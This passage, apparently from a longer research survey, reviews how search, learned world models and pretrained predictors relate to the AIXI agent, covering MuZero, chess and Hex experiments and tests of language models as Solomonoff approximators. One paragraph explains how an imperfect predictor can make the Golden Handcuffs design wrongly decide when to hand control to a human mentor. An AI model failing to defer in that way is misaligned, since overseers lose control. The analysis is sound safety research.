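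Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) separated these effects in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*. MuZero uses search for three purposes: to calculate the targets its network learns from, to choose actions while gathering experience, and to choose actions in the final test. The team switched these uses on and off in eight tasks, including Atari games, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, Go on a small board, and the control of simulated bodies. They scaled scores so that an untrained network scored 0 and full MuZero scored 100 percent.

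| Where the agent uses deep search | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere (it looks one step ahead when learning) | 46.7% |
| Learning targets only | 68.5% |
| Gathering experience only | 66.7% |
| Learning targets and gathering experience | 90.3% |
| Both of these and the final test | 100% |

Removing search from the final test lowered the median score by about 10 points, and removing it everywhere lowered it by more than 50. Most of the benefit of search therefore came from its role in training the network. The effect varied widely between tasks, however, and search during the test was crucial in Go and in Acrobot, where the agent has to swing up a jointed arm.

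Deep search was rarely necessary even in training. Agents that looked only two steps ahead learned to play Sokoban and Go reasonably well. When finished agents ran 625 simulations per move, many more than in training, their median score fell 4.7 points below the normal version's, possibly because small errors in the learned model add up when the agent plans many steps ahead.

In the experiment most relevant to AIXI, Hamrick and colleagues replaced Monte Carlo tree search with breadth-first search, which examines every action at one depth before going deeper. Like expectimax, this method doesn't use learned move probabilities to narrow the search. They gave it a perfect simulator of each task and the trained network's estimates of how good each position was. Performance fell sharply with any amount of search. In Sokoban, which has only five actions, an agent that tried all five in the simulator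 did much worse than one that followed the network's first choice.

Hamrick and colleagues attribute this to how the network learned. Its estimates were accurate for positions its own play tended to reach, but often wrong elsewhere. An exhaustive search visits many unfamiliar positions, and an overestimate of any one of them can decide the move. AIXI avoids this problem by calculating all rewards up to its horizon, but a search that must stop early needs estimates. Even with guided tree search, replacing the learned model with the perfect simulator raised the median score by only about 2 points.

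These results come from agents trained on one task at a time, mostly on tasks with no randomness and little hidden information. Hamrick and colleagues suspect that the popular test environments don't require much sophisticated reasoning. Even their weakest version used the world model to look one step ahead, so the study never removed the model completely.

A follow-up to MuZero, *Online and Offline Reinforcement Learning by Planning with a Learned Model* (2021), indicates that learning a world model can help an agent even if it doesn't search with the model. The agents learned from recorded Atari games. Training the network to predict five steps ahead improved play considerably, even when the agent chose its actions using only one-step predictions. Learning to predict further ahead had apparently improved the agent's heuristics.

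### Grandmaster chess without explicit search

If search mainly improves the heuristics, a network with good enough heuristics might not need search. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested this in chess with a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. They took positions from 10 million human games and used the chess engine Stockfish 16 to estimate the chance of winning after each legal move. Their largest network, with 270 million parameters, learned to predict these estimates. It scores every legal move and plays the highest-scoring one, which is the rule that AIQI follows.

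The network reached a rating of 2,895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess, which is grandmaster level. It can't have memorised its moves, because nearly every game soon reaches a position that was not in the training data. It also solved 95.4 percent of 10,000 chess puzzles, compared with 95.6 percent for AlphaZero with tree search.

Against other programs the network's rating was only 2,299, while Stockfish, with the settings that produced the training data, was rated 2,713. Ruoss and colleagues suggest three possible reasons why the network rated lower against programs than against people: people resign lost games but programs play on, the two groups' ratings may not be comparable, and programs may exploit the network's occasional tactical mistakes more effectively.

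A player without search can struggle to finish a won game. Several moves may all look certain to win, and because the network has no memory of its earlier moves, it can drift from one winning plan to another. The researchers worked around this by consulting Stockfish whenever the network's top five moves all had an estimated winning chance above 99 percent. The Lichess ratings therefore reflect a little search, in positions that were already won.

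Most of the search happened before training. The data contained 15.3 billion estimates, each of which took Stockfish 50 milliseconds, for a total of about 24 years on a single processor. The network compresses the results of that search. Ruoss and colleagues note that a network trained this way is unlikely to do much better than its teacher. The method can reproduce an existing skill without search, but it first needs a system that has the skill.

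"Without search" also describes only the code around the network. A transformer might carry out something like a short search within its layers. In smaller networks with a fixed number of parameters, puzzle accuracy was 54.7 percent with 2 layers, 40.5 percent with 4 and 81.3 percent with 16. More layers allow more sequential calculation, so the overall rise is consistent with hidden search but doesn't prove it.

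Ruoss and colleagues also tested two self-taught chess programs, AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, with and without tree search. The "network alone" chess figures below are for the networks that evaluate positions.

| Program | Network alone | With tree search | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero (Go) | 3,055 | 5,185 | 2,130 |
| AlphaZero (chess) | 1,992 | 2,470 | 478 |
| Leela Chess Zero (chess) | 2,418 | 2,858 | 440 |

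The gain from search was much smaller in chess. The chess programs ran only 400 simulations per move, while AlphaGo Zero had five seconds on four specialised chips, so the difference doesn't have to come from the games. The two chess programs played in the same tournament, so their ratings can be compared with each other, but not directly with the Go ratings, which come from a separate pool of players.

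### The exchange rate between training and search

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured how much search a better-trained network can replace. Jones used AlphaZero's method to train about 200 networks of various sizes to play Hex, a game in which two players each try to connect their own sides of a board. He saved copies at different stages of training and tested them with search trees of 1 to 512 positions per move. On the 9 × 9 board, a player with ten times as much training compute needed only about one fifteenth of the search compute to play equally well.

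Suppose a player needs 450 units of search compute per move to reach a certain rating. A player with ten times the training would need about 30 units, and one with a hundred times would need about 2. More training can't reduce the search below a single position, because a player has to evaluate the network at least once.

Training uses compute once, but search uses it on every move, so the better balance depends on how much the player will be used. At Jones's rate, training ten times as much lowers total compute if search would otherwise use more than roughly ten times the original training compute. A player meant for only a few games should get less training and do more search. Jones had expected that gaining strength through search would take much less compute than gaining it through training. He explains the near-even exchange by noting that search has to find a good move in only one position,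 while training has to improve play in all of them.

Ten times as much training compute added about 500 Elo points until play was nearly perfect, and a player with twice its opponent's compute won about two thirds of the time. Adding one row and one column to the board multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by 7. According to *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024), other researchers found a similar relation between compute and strength in Connect Four and Pentago.

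Hex is unusually well suited to studying the trade-off between training and search, because its rules are simple and a single graphics card could train a perfect 9 × 9 player in under three hours. Jones measured this trade-off only in networks that had already learned from tree search, so his results don't show how much raw search it would take to replace learning. For individual networks, the benefit of a larger search tree eventually levelled off, which suggests a limit to how much search can help.

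The computer scientist Richard Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* has inspired a broader argument that if search is at the heart of intelligence, more compute means more search and therefore more intelligence. Genewein and colleagues reply that brute force fails outside toy problems and that gains come from more efficient search. The game experiments support this. Better networks made the same search much stronger in Go, and breadth-first search failed in Hamrick's tasks even with a perfect simulator. But making search more efficient also took a lot of compute. AlphaGo Zero learned its heuristics from 29 million games of self-play, and the chess transformer's heuristics required 24 processor-years of Stockfish's time. Much of the compute had therefore been moved from play to preparation, not eliminated.

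### Language models that write their own world models

Games like Go and chess have exact rules and a clear result, and each of the networks above learned from data about its own game. Language-model agents start with broad knowledge from text and can attempt tasks they have never practised. *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (2024) distinguishes external planning, in which a separate search program explores possible futures with the model's help, from internal planning, in which the model works through the possibilities in its own text.

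One external method has a language model write the world model as a computer program. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (2025), the language model reads a game's rules and some sample play, then writes code for the legal moves, their effects and the final score. Monte Carlo tree search uses this code to plan. The language model also writes a heuristic function that estimates how good a position is, which significantly improved the search even with a good world model.

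*When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) repeated the basic comparison on two known games. In Connect Four, a language model that wrote the rules as code for a tree search won 29 games to 1 against the same model choosing moves directly. The code predicted the effects of moves with perfect accuracy, and all the paper's experiments together cost about $2. The winning version had both an explicit world model and a search, so the score doesn't show how much each contributed. The paper also distinguishes a world model's accuracy from its adequacy for play, because a program that passes its accuracy tests can still lose games.

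This success depended on a game whose rules fit into a short program. *GATS* (2026) shows the same dependence in planning tasks outside board games. Its agent searches with a world model made of three layers: written specifications of each action, records of what earlier actions did, and a language model's predictions. The agent solved all the artificial test tasks without consulting the language model during planning, and removing that layer made no difference. But the tasks came with action specifications, and the records came from tasks of the same kind. The paper predicts that the language model will become essential in open-ended domains, where nobody has specified the actions.

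### Removing the world model from an agent

Other experiments start with an agent that has an explicit world model, then remove the model. Wang, Wu and Xu (2025), in *Cogito, Ergo Ludo*, built an agent from a language model with 4 billion parameters. The agent starts a game without the rules, and after each attempt it writes down the rules it has inferred, along with advice on strategy. Before each action, it uses these notes to predict what every possible action would do. Reinforcement learning also adjusts the language model itself.

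In a small version of Minesweeper, the agent's success rate rose to 54 percent. When Wang and colleagues removed the rulebook, the rate stayed low and barely improved with training. A version that wrote its rules only once improved at first and then got worse, probably because those rules had gaps or errors.

The same language model without training solved only 26 percent of the puzzles even when the researchers gave it the correct rules, so an accurate world model was not enough. To see what the training had added, Wang and colleagues took an agent trained on another game, Frozen Lake, in which the player crosses a grid while avoiding holes. With the language model's weights frozen, the agent wrote a new rulebook for Minesweeper and solved 47 percent of the puzzles, so most of the improvement did not require training on Minesweeper. The training seems to have taught a general skill at learning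 and using rules, but the agent also wrote new strategy advice, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. All the puzzles were small, at most 6 × 6 squares.

Removing a world model can make a task take more computation without making it impossible. *Learning Abstractions for Hierarchical Planning in Program-Synthesis Agents* (Ahmed, Irie and colleagues, 2026) tests an agent called TheoryCoder-2 on 13 small grid games. A language model writes code that describes the game, along with general actions such as "pick up the key", and ordinary planning programs then find the moves. The paper measures computation in tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes.

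The full agent used 121,529 tokens for all the games. A version without the executable world model and planners had to plan in words and used 267,180. Ahmed and colleagues conclude that these components improved the agent's efficiency but not its ability to solve the tasks. The plain reasoning model o4-mini used 157,206 tokens, fewer than the version that planned in words, though it failed some harder levels. The comparison doesn't show that an explicit world model always saves many tokens.

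Most of the token savings came from reusing what the agent had already learned. In a group of key-and-door games, the full agent used about 42,000 tokens on the first two levels, where it learned to pick up keys and unlock doors. It then needed only 2,000 to 2,500 for each of three harder levels that combined the two skills. A version that started every level from scratch needed about 45,000 for each of those three. As in Hex, early learning reduced the computation needed for later decisions. The agent received each game as a text description of separate objects, so it never had to identify the objects from images.

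*MCP-Cosmos* (2026) tested whether a stronger planner could make up for a missing world model in agents that complete tasks by calling software tools. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the planner, an agent without a world model averaged 29.78 tool calls per task. Agents with the same planner and a world model to predict the results of actions averaged between 1.12 and 7.91. The stronger planner compensated by trying many more actions in the real environment. Fewer calls aren't always better, since an agent can also make fewer calls by checking its work less. Trial and error would be a poor substitute for prediction where mistakes are permanent.

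### The same search with a different language model

*LLMZero* (2026) is the clearest recent test of heuristics, because it kept the search and replaced the model that guided it. Its agents use tree search to find good settings for training another language model, and each attempt is scored by the trained model's accuracy on a test. The guiding language model proposes what to try next and stops unpromising runs early.

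| Method | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Standard training settings, no search | 44.0% |
| Search guided by Claude Haiku 4.5 | 39.5% |
| Search guided by Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55.5% |
| Search guided by Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.5% |

With the weakest guide, the search did worse than no search. The strongest guide scored 22 points higher than the weakest using the same search algorithm. When the strongest model saw only the score of each training run, without the detailed measurements, accuracy fell from 61.5 to 49.5 percent. The guide's usefulness therefore depended on both its ability and the information it had. A stronger language model knows more about training methods and also reasons better, so swapping models can't show which advantage mattered.

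*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) reached a similar conclusion by testing four language models with a range of prompting strategies and agent designs, on problems that took between 2 and 30 actions to solve. The agents failed in most cases, usually by choosing an action that was impossible in the current situation. The most expensive strategies cost 20 to 30 times more without improving average success, and the results depended mainly on the underlying model. The paper advises developers to add a program that blocks impossible actions, which in effect gives the agent a small piece of an exact world model.

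Those failures don't set a general limit on language-model agents. Genewein and colleagues cite a case in which AI translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, a job with far more than 30 steps. Unlike in the test problems, an agent working on software can run the code and see what went wrong.

Agents in the planning tests also rarely recognised that a problem had no solution. A complete search can prove this if the world model is correct. *Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning* (2026) replaced its agent's exact search with a single request to a language model and kept the rest, including a check that every plan was valid. The modified agent could still reject an invalid plan, but it could no longer guarantee the shortest plan or prove that a task was impossible, since a language model can fail to find a plan that exists.

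### Reasoning in text

*Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) tested whether the long trains of thought that reasoning models write before answering work like a search through possible futures. The study turned the models' written reasoning about the game four-in-a-row into search trees, then fitted several mathematical models to find out which parts of the trees predicted the chosen moves. The language models wrote about positions several moves ahead, but the mathematical model that best explained their choices ignored those positions completely.

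The language models also searched less deeply than people. Their results depended more on how many alternatives they considered than on how far ahead they looked, whereas depth was the main factor for human players. This evidence is weaker than an ablation would provide, because the researchers compared explanations of the models' behaviour without removing any of the reasoning. A model might also have calculated further ahead than its text showed. Still, the result suggests that the length of a written plan is not a reliable measure of how much planning took place.

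Extra reasoning did help in a less game-like task. *MADE* (2026) is a set of simulated environments in which agents search for new stable materials. An agent proposes a structure, receives a result, and uses it to choose the next proposal, up to a limit of 50 tests. Performance improved as the language model took more steps of reasoning and tool use before each proposal. In the planning tests above, devoting more resources to elaborate strategies did not help on average. The difference may be that the materials agent receives new information between its steps.

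The researchers also removed the agent's scoring tool, a fast learned estimate of a structure's energy used to rank candidates, and performance improved. The scores had apparently led the agent away from good materials, much as inaccurate value estimates hurt breadth-first search in Hamrick's experiments. Removing a tool that generated candidate structures made only a small difference, because the language model's own proposals were already reasonable. Removing information about the structures harmed performance, because a material's energy depends strongly on its structure.

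Even this task has a precise measure of success, because a candidate counts as stable if its calculated energy is close enough to that of the best known alternatives. Many open-ended tasks have no such measure. An agent that runs a business or a research programme may wait months for a result, and people may disagree about whether it was good. Researchers would have to agree on a score before they could measure how much an ablation reduced performance on such tasks.

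## Trained predictors as approximations of Solomonoff induction

A language model learns to predict text, and in doing so acquires most of the broad knowledge it brings to a new task. Solomonoff induction, the part of AIXI that models the world, is also a method of prediction. Several researchers have therefore asked whether training a large network on varied data produces a rough, computable version of it. If so, developers already know how to approximate the world model that AIXI needs unlimited compute to build.

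### Prediction and compression

Any good predictor can also compress data. Arithmetic coding stores a symbol in about $\log_2(1/p)$ bits, where $p$ is the probability the predictor gave that symbol. A symbol with a probability of 1/2 takes 1 bit, one with 1/8 takes 3 bits, and one with 0.99 takes about 0.014 bits. A receiver with the same predictor can recover the data exactly. The total number of bits is the log-loss, which is also what developers minimise when they train a language model to predict text. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* (2026) reviews a series of studies by the same researchers that treat training as a search for better compression.

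Solomonoff's predictor is the theoretical limit of this approach. It would store a string $x$ in at most about $K(x)$ bits, where $K(x)$ is the string's Kolmogorov complexity. The Hutter Prize encourages practical progress toward this limit by paying people to compress 1 gigabyte of Wikipedia as small as they can with limited computation. According to *An Introduction to Compression-Based Machine Learning* (2026), the top entry is a variant of CMIX, which combines many neural networks to predict each bit.

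Large language models compress text very well, but the receiver also needs the model to decompress it. A network with 7 billion parameters at 2 bytes each takes up 14 gigabytes, fourteen times the size of the text in the contest. Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Compression via Pre-trained Transformers*, report that large pretrained models do worse than standard compression programs once the parameters count towards the compressed size. They trained smaller transformers on 165 gigabytes of text, images or sound to find a model size at which the total is competitive.

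A sender and receiver can avoid transmitting a network's parameters by each training an identical copy as the data arrive, a method called prequential coding. *In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor* shows that the usual loss for next-token prediction is equivalent to this method. A network that learns from few examples gives a short code, so minimizing the loss favors fast learning as well as accurate final predictions.

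### Why varied data leads to a Bayesian mixture

A network could be trained on millions of short sequences of coin tosses, half from coins that land heads 90 percent of the time and half from coins that land heads 10 percent of the time. The network isn't told which kind of coin produced each sequence. Of the sequences that begin with a head, 82 percent have another head next, so the network minimises its log-loss by predicting heads with a probability of 0.82. After two heads, the best prediction is about 0.89. Bayes' rule gives the same numbers. The network's parameters are fixed after training, but its predictions still change with each toss as a Bayesian learner's would.

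The same reasoning applies to any collection of data sources. The predictor with the lowest possible log-loss is the mixture

$$\xi(x) = \sum_\nu w_\nu\,\nu(x)$$

where $\nu(x)$ is the probability that source $\nu$ produces $x$, and the weight $w_\nu$ is the share of training sequences that come from that source. On average, this mixture uses at most $\log_2(1/w_\nu)$ more bits than a predictor that knew the true source from the start. For a source that supplied one training sequence in a thousand, the extra cost is at most about 10 bits, however long the sequence runs.

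The proof assumes that the network is large enough to represent the mixture and that training finds the lowest possible loss, but real models fall short of these conditions. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* cites a test of a property that every Bayesian predictor must have when the order of the data doesn't matter. If such a predictor gives heads a probability of 0.7, the probabilities it would give heads after one more toss, weighted by how probable it rates each outcome of that toss, must also average 0.7. Leading language models systematically violated this rule. The review correctly notes that the theory guarantees Bayesian behaviour only at the lowest possible loss, but this makes the theory harder to test on real models.

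### Networks trained on random programs

The weights in the mixture come from the training data, so approximating Solomonoff induction requires data generated more often by short programs than by long ones. Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, produced such data by running random programs on a universal Turing machine. The universal prior is impossible to compute exactly, but it is easy to sample from an approximation, because a random program is more likely to be a particular short program than a particular long one.

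Grau-Moya and colleagues generated training data with BrainPhoque, a machine with seven instructions. Each program could run for 1,000 steps, use 200 memory cells and print up to 256 symbols. They trained networks on the output alone to predict each symbol from those before it. They proved that a network with the lowest possible loss on such data would match a computable version of Solomonoff's prior, which approaches the real one as the limits on program length, running time and output length increase. They also proved that the programs don't have to be uniformly random. Choosing instructions with different probabilities gave them 137 times as many interesting programs without losing universality.

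The researchers trained several types of network in three sizes, each on 64 million sequences. They used two other kinds of data besides random programs.

| Training data | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sequences from random prediction suffix trees | Context tree weighting, which is exactly optimal here | The largest transformer matched it, and the largest LSTM (an older type of network) came close |
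| 15 tasks such as arithmetic and reversing strings | The true source | The largest transformer did best by a clear margin |
| Output of random programs | A limit based on the length of the program behind each sequence | Every type of network beat the limit |

The first result is the strongest evidence that a network can learn to act as a Bayesian mixture, because it compares the network with the exact answer. But the mixture covers only suffix trees, the narrow class of models that MC-AIXI-CTW used. The comparison for random programs is much weaker, because many programs can print the same sequence, and Solomonoff's predictor adds up the weights of all of them, while the limit uses the weight of only one. So a network can do better than the limit and still be far from Solomonoff's predictor.

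Larger networks generally made better predictions on all three kinds of data, and sequences from longer programs were harder to predict. Transformers trained only on random programs also became slightly more accurate on the 15 tasks, while LSTMs showed the most transfer to the suffix trees.

Transformers trained on sequences of 256 symbols did badly on sequences of 1,024. *Transformers As Approximations of Solomonoff Induction* (Young and Witbrock, 2024) suggests that this may be because the networks labelled each symbol with its absolute position and had never seen positions beyond 256. Whatever the cause, the failure shows that the networks had not learned a fully general method of prediction.

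Random programs also contain little information about our world. One of them could in principle print the works of Shakespeare, but the chance of drawing it is negligible. Grau-Moya and colleagues note that books, code and conversations suit human tasks much better, because people produced them. Random programs can teach a network how to find patterns, but most knowledge of chemistry or traffic has to come from other data.

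### Small average errors and large rare ones

No trained network can have all the strengths of Solomonoff induction. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) cites the philosopher Tom Sterkenburg's finding that no computable approximation can have any of its optimality properties. In practice, it matters more how much accuracy a network loses by only coming close to the ideal mixture.

In *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, Li and Teng (2026) studied a predictor whose log-loss exceeds the minimum by at most $\eta$ bits per sequence, on average over the training data. They proved that the weighted average of its excess squared error over all sources is at most about $0.69\,\eta$. But for a single source with weight $w$, the excess can be as large as a constant times $\eta/w$. Under the universal prior, $1/w$ roughly doubles with each extra bit in the source's description.

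The proof relies on rare openings. Suppose one training sequence in $2^{20}$, or about a million, begins in a certain way, and a flawed network then gives probability 1/2 to each of the two possible values of the next 10,485 symbols. This adds at most 1 bit of loss per symbol, so the average loss per sequence rises by less than 0.01 bits. Now take a source that has a weight of $2^{-20}$ in the ideal mixture, always begins this way, and then continues predictably. On this source, the flawed network's total squared error is more than 5,200, whereas the ideal mixture's is at most about 14.

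Li and Teng suggest that this helps explain how a model can have excellent average scores and still fail badly in unusual situations. The theorem shows that such a predictor can exist, but not that training usually produces one. A possible remedy is to give a family of tasks a chosen share $\lambda$ of the training data. The limit on error for that family then depends on $\lambda$, not on how rare the tasks were originally. Raising the share from one in a million to one in a hundred makes the term that depends on $\eta$ 10,000 times smaller. Developers can therefore choose where a predictor is reliable, though doing so somewhat weakens the guarantee for everything else.

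### Whether language models approximate Solomonoff induction

The theorem about random programs does not cover language models, because they learn from human text. Wan and Mei nevertheless argued in 2025 that language models are computable approximations of Solomonoff induction. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, who criticize the argument in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026), describe it as claiming that ordinary training approximates Solomonoff's prior and that next-token prediction approximates the induction. Wan and Mei later made explicit their assumption that the prior they construct from the model is already close to Solomonoff's, so the argument assumes much of its conclusion.

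A weaker version of the claim has some independent support. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* reports that large networks trained on text can also compress other kinds of data competitively, so they have learned more than the statistics of words. Grau-Moya and colleagues note that networks also tend to favour simple functions even before training. In *From SLT to AIT*, Bushnaq (2025) derived a limit on the prediction error of an idealised Bayesian form of network learning. The limit also holds for data unlike the training data, and its derivation connects this kind of learning to the theory behind Kolmogorov complexity.

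Zenil and colleagues object that log-loss only makes a model fit the probabilities in its data. It gives no extra weight to shorter programs, and more compute improves the fit without changing this. They are right that the objective alone does not produce Solomonoff induction, but it does lead towards Solomonoff's predictor when the data come from random programs. A model trained on text approaches a mixture that weights each source by how often it appears in the text, which may differ greatly from weighting it by the length of its program.

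They also cite a test of 26 language models, with 0.8 to 35 billion parameters, on predicting sequences of digits produced by a known set of 177,591 small programs. The test compared the models with a simple counting rule, which MC-AIXI-CTW also uses in the leaves of its trees. A mixture that gives this rule a weight of 0.10 uses at most $\log_2(1/0.10) \approx 3.32$ bits more than the rule itself. After 24 symbols, the best language model had used 4.5 bits more than the rule, the median model 36.5 and the worst 128.

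The limit of 3.32 bits depends on the chosen weight of 0.10, so it is not a fair test of Solomonoff induction. Solomonoff's predictor would weight the counting rule by the length of its program, and that weight could be much smaller. Over 256 symbols, the three models closest to the limit settled at 7 to 13 bits behind the rule, as would a mixture that gave the rule a weight between 1/128 and 1/8,192. The other models kept falling further behind, which is stronger evidence against the claim because a true mixture can lose only a fixed number of bits to any rule it contains. However, 256 symbols may be too few to show where the loss would stop.

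The models also gave some probability to symbols other than the expected digits. This may be sensible in ordinary text, where a comma or a new line could follow, but in this test it increases the number of bits needed to encode the digits. Neither larger size nor further training after the initial stage clearly brought the models closer to Solomonoff's weighting. The tests did not include the largest current models. Zenil and colleagues say that some systems from leading developers, including Fable and Astra, are no longer purely statistical because they also build explicit models such as programs. They consider these systems better candidates for higher forms of induction, though still limited.

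Language models much more plausibly approximate a Bayesian mixture over the processes that produce human text, with uneven accuracy, than perform Solomonoff induction. There is little support for the claim that they literally do the latter. The approximation may also be more useful to an agent that has to act in our world, because a language model has already learned from a vast record of that world.

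### When a predictor guides actions

Good predictions of recorded data do not guarantee good plans. The central difficulty in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (Suwandi, 2026) is that a planner's choice of actions determines which predictions matter. If a world model overestimates how good the results of one rare action would be, the planner will tend to choose that action.

In one of Suwandi's examples, an agent makes a series of yes-or-no choices and then receives a reward of 0 or 1. Every series has a 50 percent chance of a reward except the series of all noes, which has a 25 percent chance. The model wrongly predicts a 75 percent chance for that series. With 20 choices, random choices would produce it about once in a million attempts, so the error adds less than a millionth of a bit to the average training loss. A planner that uses the model always picks that series,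 which halves its chance of a reward.

A model can also have no error on its training data and still mislead a planner. Suppose the data show only a safe action, which pays off half the time. An untried alternative would pay off 90 percent of the time, but the model predicts 10 percent. The planner always chooses the safe action, so it never observes anything that contradicts the model.

Suwandi proves that rare situations and rare actions can compound each other. If a situation has a weight of one in a thousand and the data contain the relevant action only once in a hundred times, the penalty can grow to about 100,000 times $\eta$. The two factors multiply only if the agent has already seen evidence of the rare situation when it makes the prediction in question. For rewards between 0 and 1, the error in a plan's estimated value is at most

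$$\delta + \sqrt{\tfrac{\ln 2}{2}\,c\,\eta}$$

where $\delta$ is the probability that the plan leads to a step that is more than $c$ times as likely under the plan as in the training data. If $\delta$ is 0.05, $c$ is 100 and $\eta$ is 0.0001 bits, the error is at most about 0.11.

The theorems describe worst cases and do not explain how any particular trained network behaves. But they fit the results of Hamrick and colleagues, whose exhaustive search did badly because it visited unfamiliar positions that the network overestimated. The theorems also imply that adding more kinds of tasks to the training data does not help if the data always show the same behaviour. A predictor needs to learn from a variety of actions before a planner can rely on it.

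Safety methods that rely on an ideal predictor can fail when the predictor is only approximate. Golden Handcuffs, a design by Aram Ebtekar and Michael Cohen, makes an agent hand control to a human mentor when its expected reward falls below a threshold. Suwandi shows that an agent with an approximate predictor can make the wrong decision about deferring when the expected reward is near that threshold. Raising the threshold by a large enough margin ensures that the agent always defers when the ideal version would. But even an agent that makes all the same decisions about deferring as the ideal version may choose a harmful action when it keeps control.

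### Learning as a saving of search time

The argument so far treats learning as a way to make better predictions. Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, consider tasks where a program can check any proposed answer, such as proving a theorem or writing code that passes a set of tests. An agent could solve these without learning by trying every possible answer, so the benefit of learning is speed.

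Their starting point is Levin search, which takes up to $2^{\ell}$ times as long as the best program for a task, where $\ell$ is that program's length in bits. Experience can reduce this factor, because an agent that has already learned useful parts of a solution needs fewer bits to describe the rest. Achille and Soatto prove that the greatest possible speed-up from a dataset $D$ on a task with solution $h$ satisfies

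$$\log_2(\text{speed-up}) = I(h:D)$$

where $I(h:D)$ is the information, in bits, that the data and the solution share.

Suppose the best program is 100 bits long and takes a million steps to run. At $10^{18}$ steps a second, Levin search could need about $10^{18}$ seconds to find it, more than twice the age of the universe. If the training data contain 60 of those 100 bits, learning them first cuts the time to about one second, with no change to the formula that defines the search.

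The complexity of the data's source also limits the speed-up. Data from a simple source contain few reusable parts, however much one collects. Data drawn from the universal prior would give no speed-up, because Levin search already favours short programs. This is consistent with the experiments on random programs, because the networks in them had to learn that preference for simplicity from scratch. The limit suggests that an agent needs data from complex sources, such as human work, to save much time on human problems.

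Achille and Soatto warn that larger models with more compute could become "savants" that solve problems by brute force without gaining insight that transfers to other tasks. AIXI is the extreme case, since it never has to save time. They recommend measuring success per unit of time or compute instead of accuracy alone. Their proofs apply only when a reliable checker exists and do not cover tasks where an agent must also learn what counts as success.

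### Pretraining plus planning

In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein and colleagues combine two of these ideas. The first is that pretraining a large model on varied data can be seen as a limited form of universal compression that improves with scale. The second, shown by Self-AIXI and AIQI, is that a sufficiently good predictor can do most of the planning. The AIXI "recipe" for a general agent would then be to train an increasingly universal predictor and add software for planning and decisions, with extra compute for search at run time.

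Genewein and colleagues say it is an open question how closely today's agent software follows this recipe. It is equally unclear how much fine-tuning with rewards teaches models to make decisions implicitly. The researchers call their arguments neither complete nor conclusive, and mention weaknesses in continual learning, very long contexts and robust planning. Suwandi's results are another reason for caution, because a predictor of recorded text may be unreliable about actions that rarely appear in that text.

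Still, the recipe changes what a person could do with the AIXI formula, which in 2000 required a world model that nobody could supply. Someone with a strong pretrained model can now write a short program that proposes actions, uses the model to predict their results, and chooses the action with the highest expected score. They would still have to define the score, provide the computing power for the search, and make sure that the model's predictions hold for the actions under consideration. The formula may therefore become useful once a world model exists, but how useful depends mainly on the quality of that model.

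## What the record of AI development shows about algorithms, compute and training

AIXI's formula needs a world model, and for about twenty years after Hutter published it, nobody could build a general one. The formula stayed the same while computers, data and training methods changed. Broadly capable AI systems appeared only after developers began training very large networks on huge collections of text. This history suggests that a public specification was not enough to produce such systems, although it was not a controlled test.

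### The public history of the formula

The AIXI formula has been public since 2000, and a working program based on it, MC-AIXI-CTW, existed by 2011. There is no record of any company, laboratory or government turning the formula into a powerful general agent, and the bounded versions backed by proofs were far too slow to try.

The systems that did become powerful came from other lines of research. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won the leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Google researchers introduced the transformer in 2017 as a better way to translate between languages, and OpenAI then trained a series of increasingly large transformers to predict text. Even Monte Carlo tree search, which MC-AIXI-CTW and AlphaGo both use, came from earlier programs that played Go.

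Genewein and colleagues accept that universal AI theory was arguably not the main driver of AI development. Their admission carries some weight because they include Hutter and Legg, who did much to create the theory.

The theory did give researchers a precise definition of a general agent when most of the field worked on narrow problems. Legg, who wrote his doctoral thesis under Hutter, co-founded DeepMind in 2010, and David Silver, who co-wrote the MC-AIXI-CTW paper, led the AlphaGo project. The theory may therefore have influenced which problems some leading researchers chose, although nobody can measure how much. It has also helped to explain methods that already worked. Grau-Moya and colleagues proved in 2024 that training on random programs can approach Solomonoff's predictor, but by then developers had been scaling up text prediction for years.

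This history is good evidence that a specification does little without the other ingredients, but weaker evidence about how much efficient methods matter. The transformer's design has also been public, since 2017, but unlike AIXI it runs on real hardware. Researchers have tried to separate the contribution of such methods from that of growth in compute.

### Hardware, spending and algorithms

Genewein and colleagues estimate the growth of effective compute, which is physical computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. They give a yearly growth rate for each of three factors. Because the factors multiply, the last column compares their logarithms.

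| Factor | Growth per year | Share of total growth |
|---|---|---|
| Computation per dollar | 1.5 times | 17% |
| Spending on hardware | 2.5 times | 38% |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 3 times | 45% |

The product is 11.25, rounded down to 10. Algorithms appear to be the largest single factor, though hardware and spending together contribute slightly more. All three rates are uncertain, and the rate for algorithms is the hardest to measure.

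Algorithmic efficiency is the amount of compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. If an older training method takes $10^{20}$ arithmetic operations to reach a certain score and a newer one takes $2.5 \times 10^{19}$, the newer method has a compute-equivalent gain of 4. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) define the gain as a function $f(C)$ instead of a single number, so that it can vary with scale. The new method needs $C/f(C)$ operations to match the performance the old method reaches with $C$ operations.

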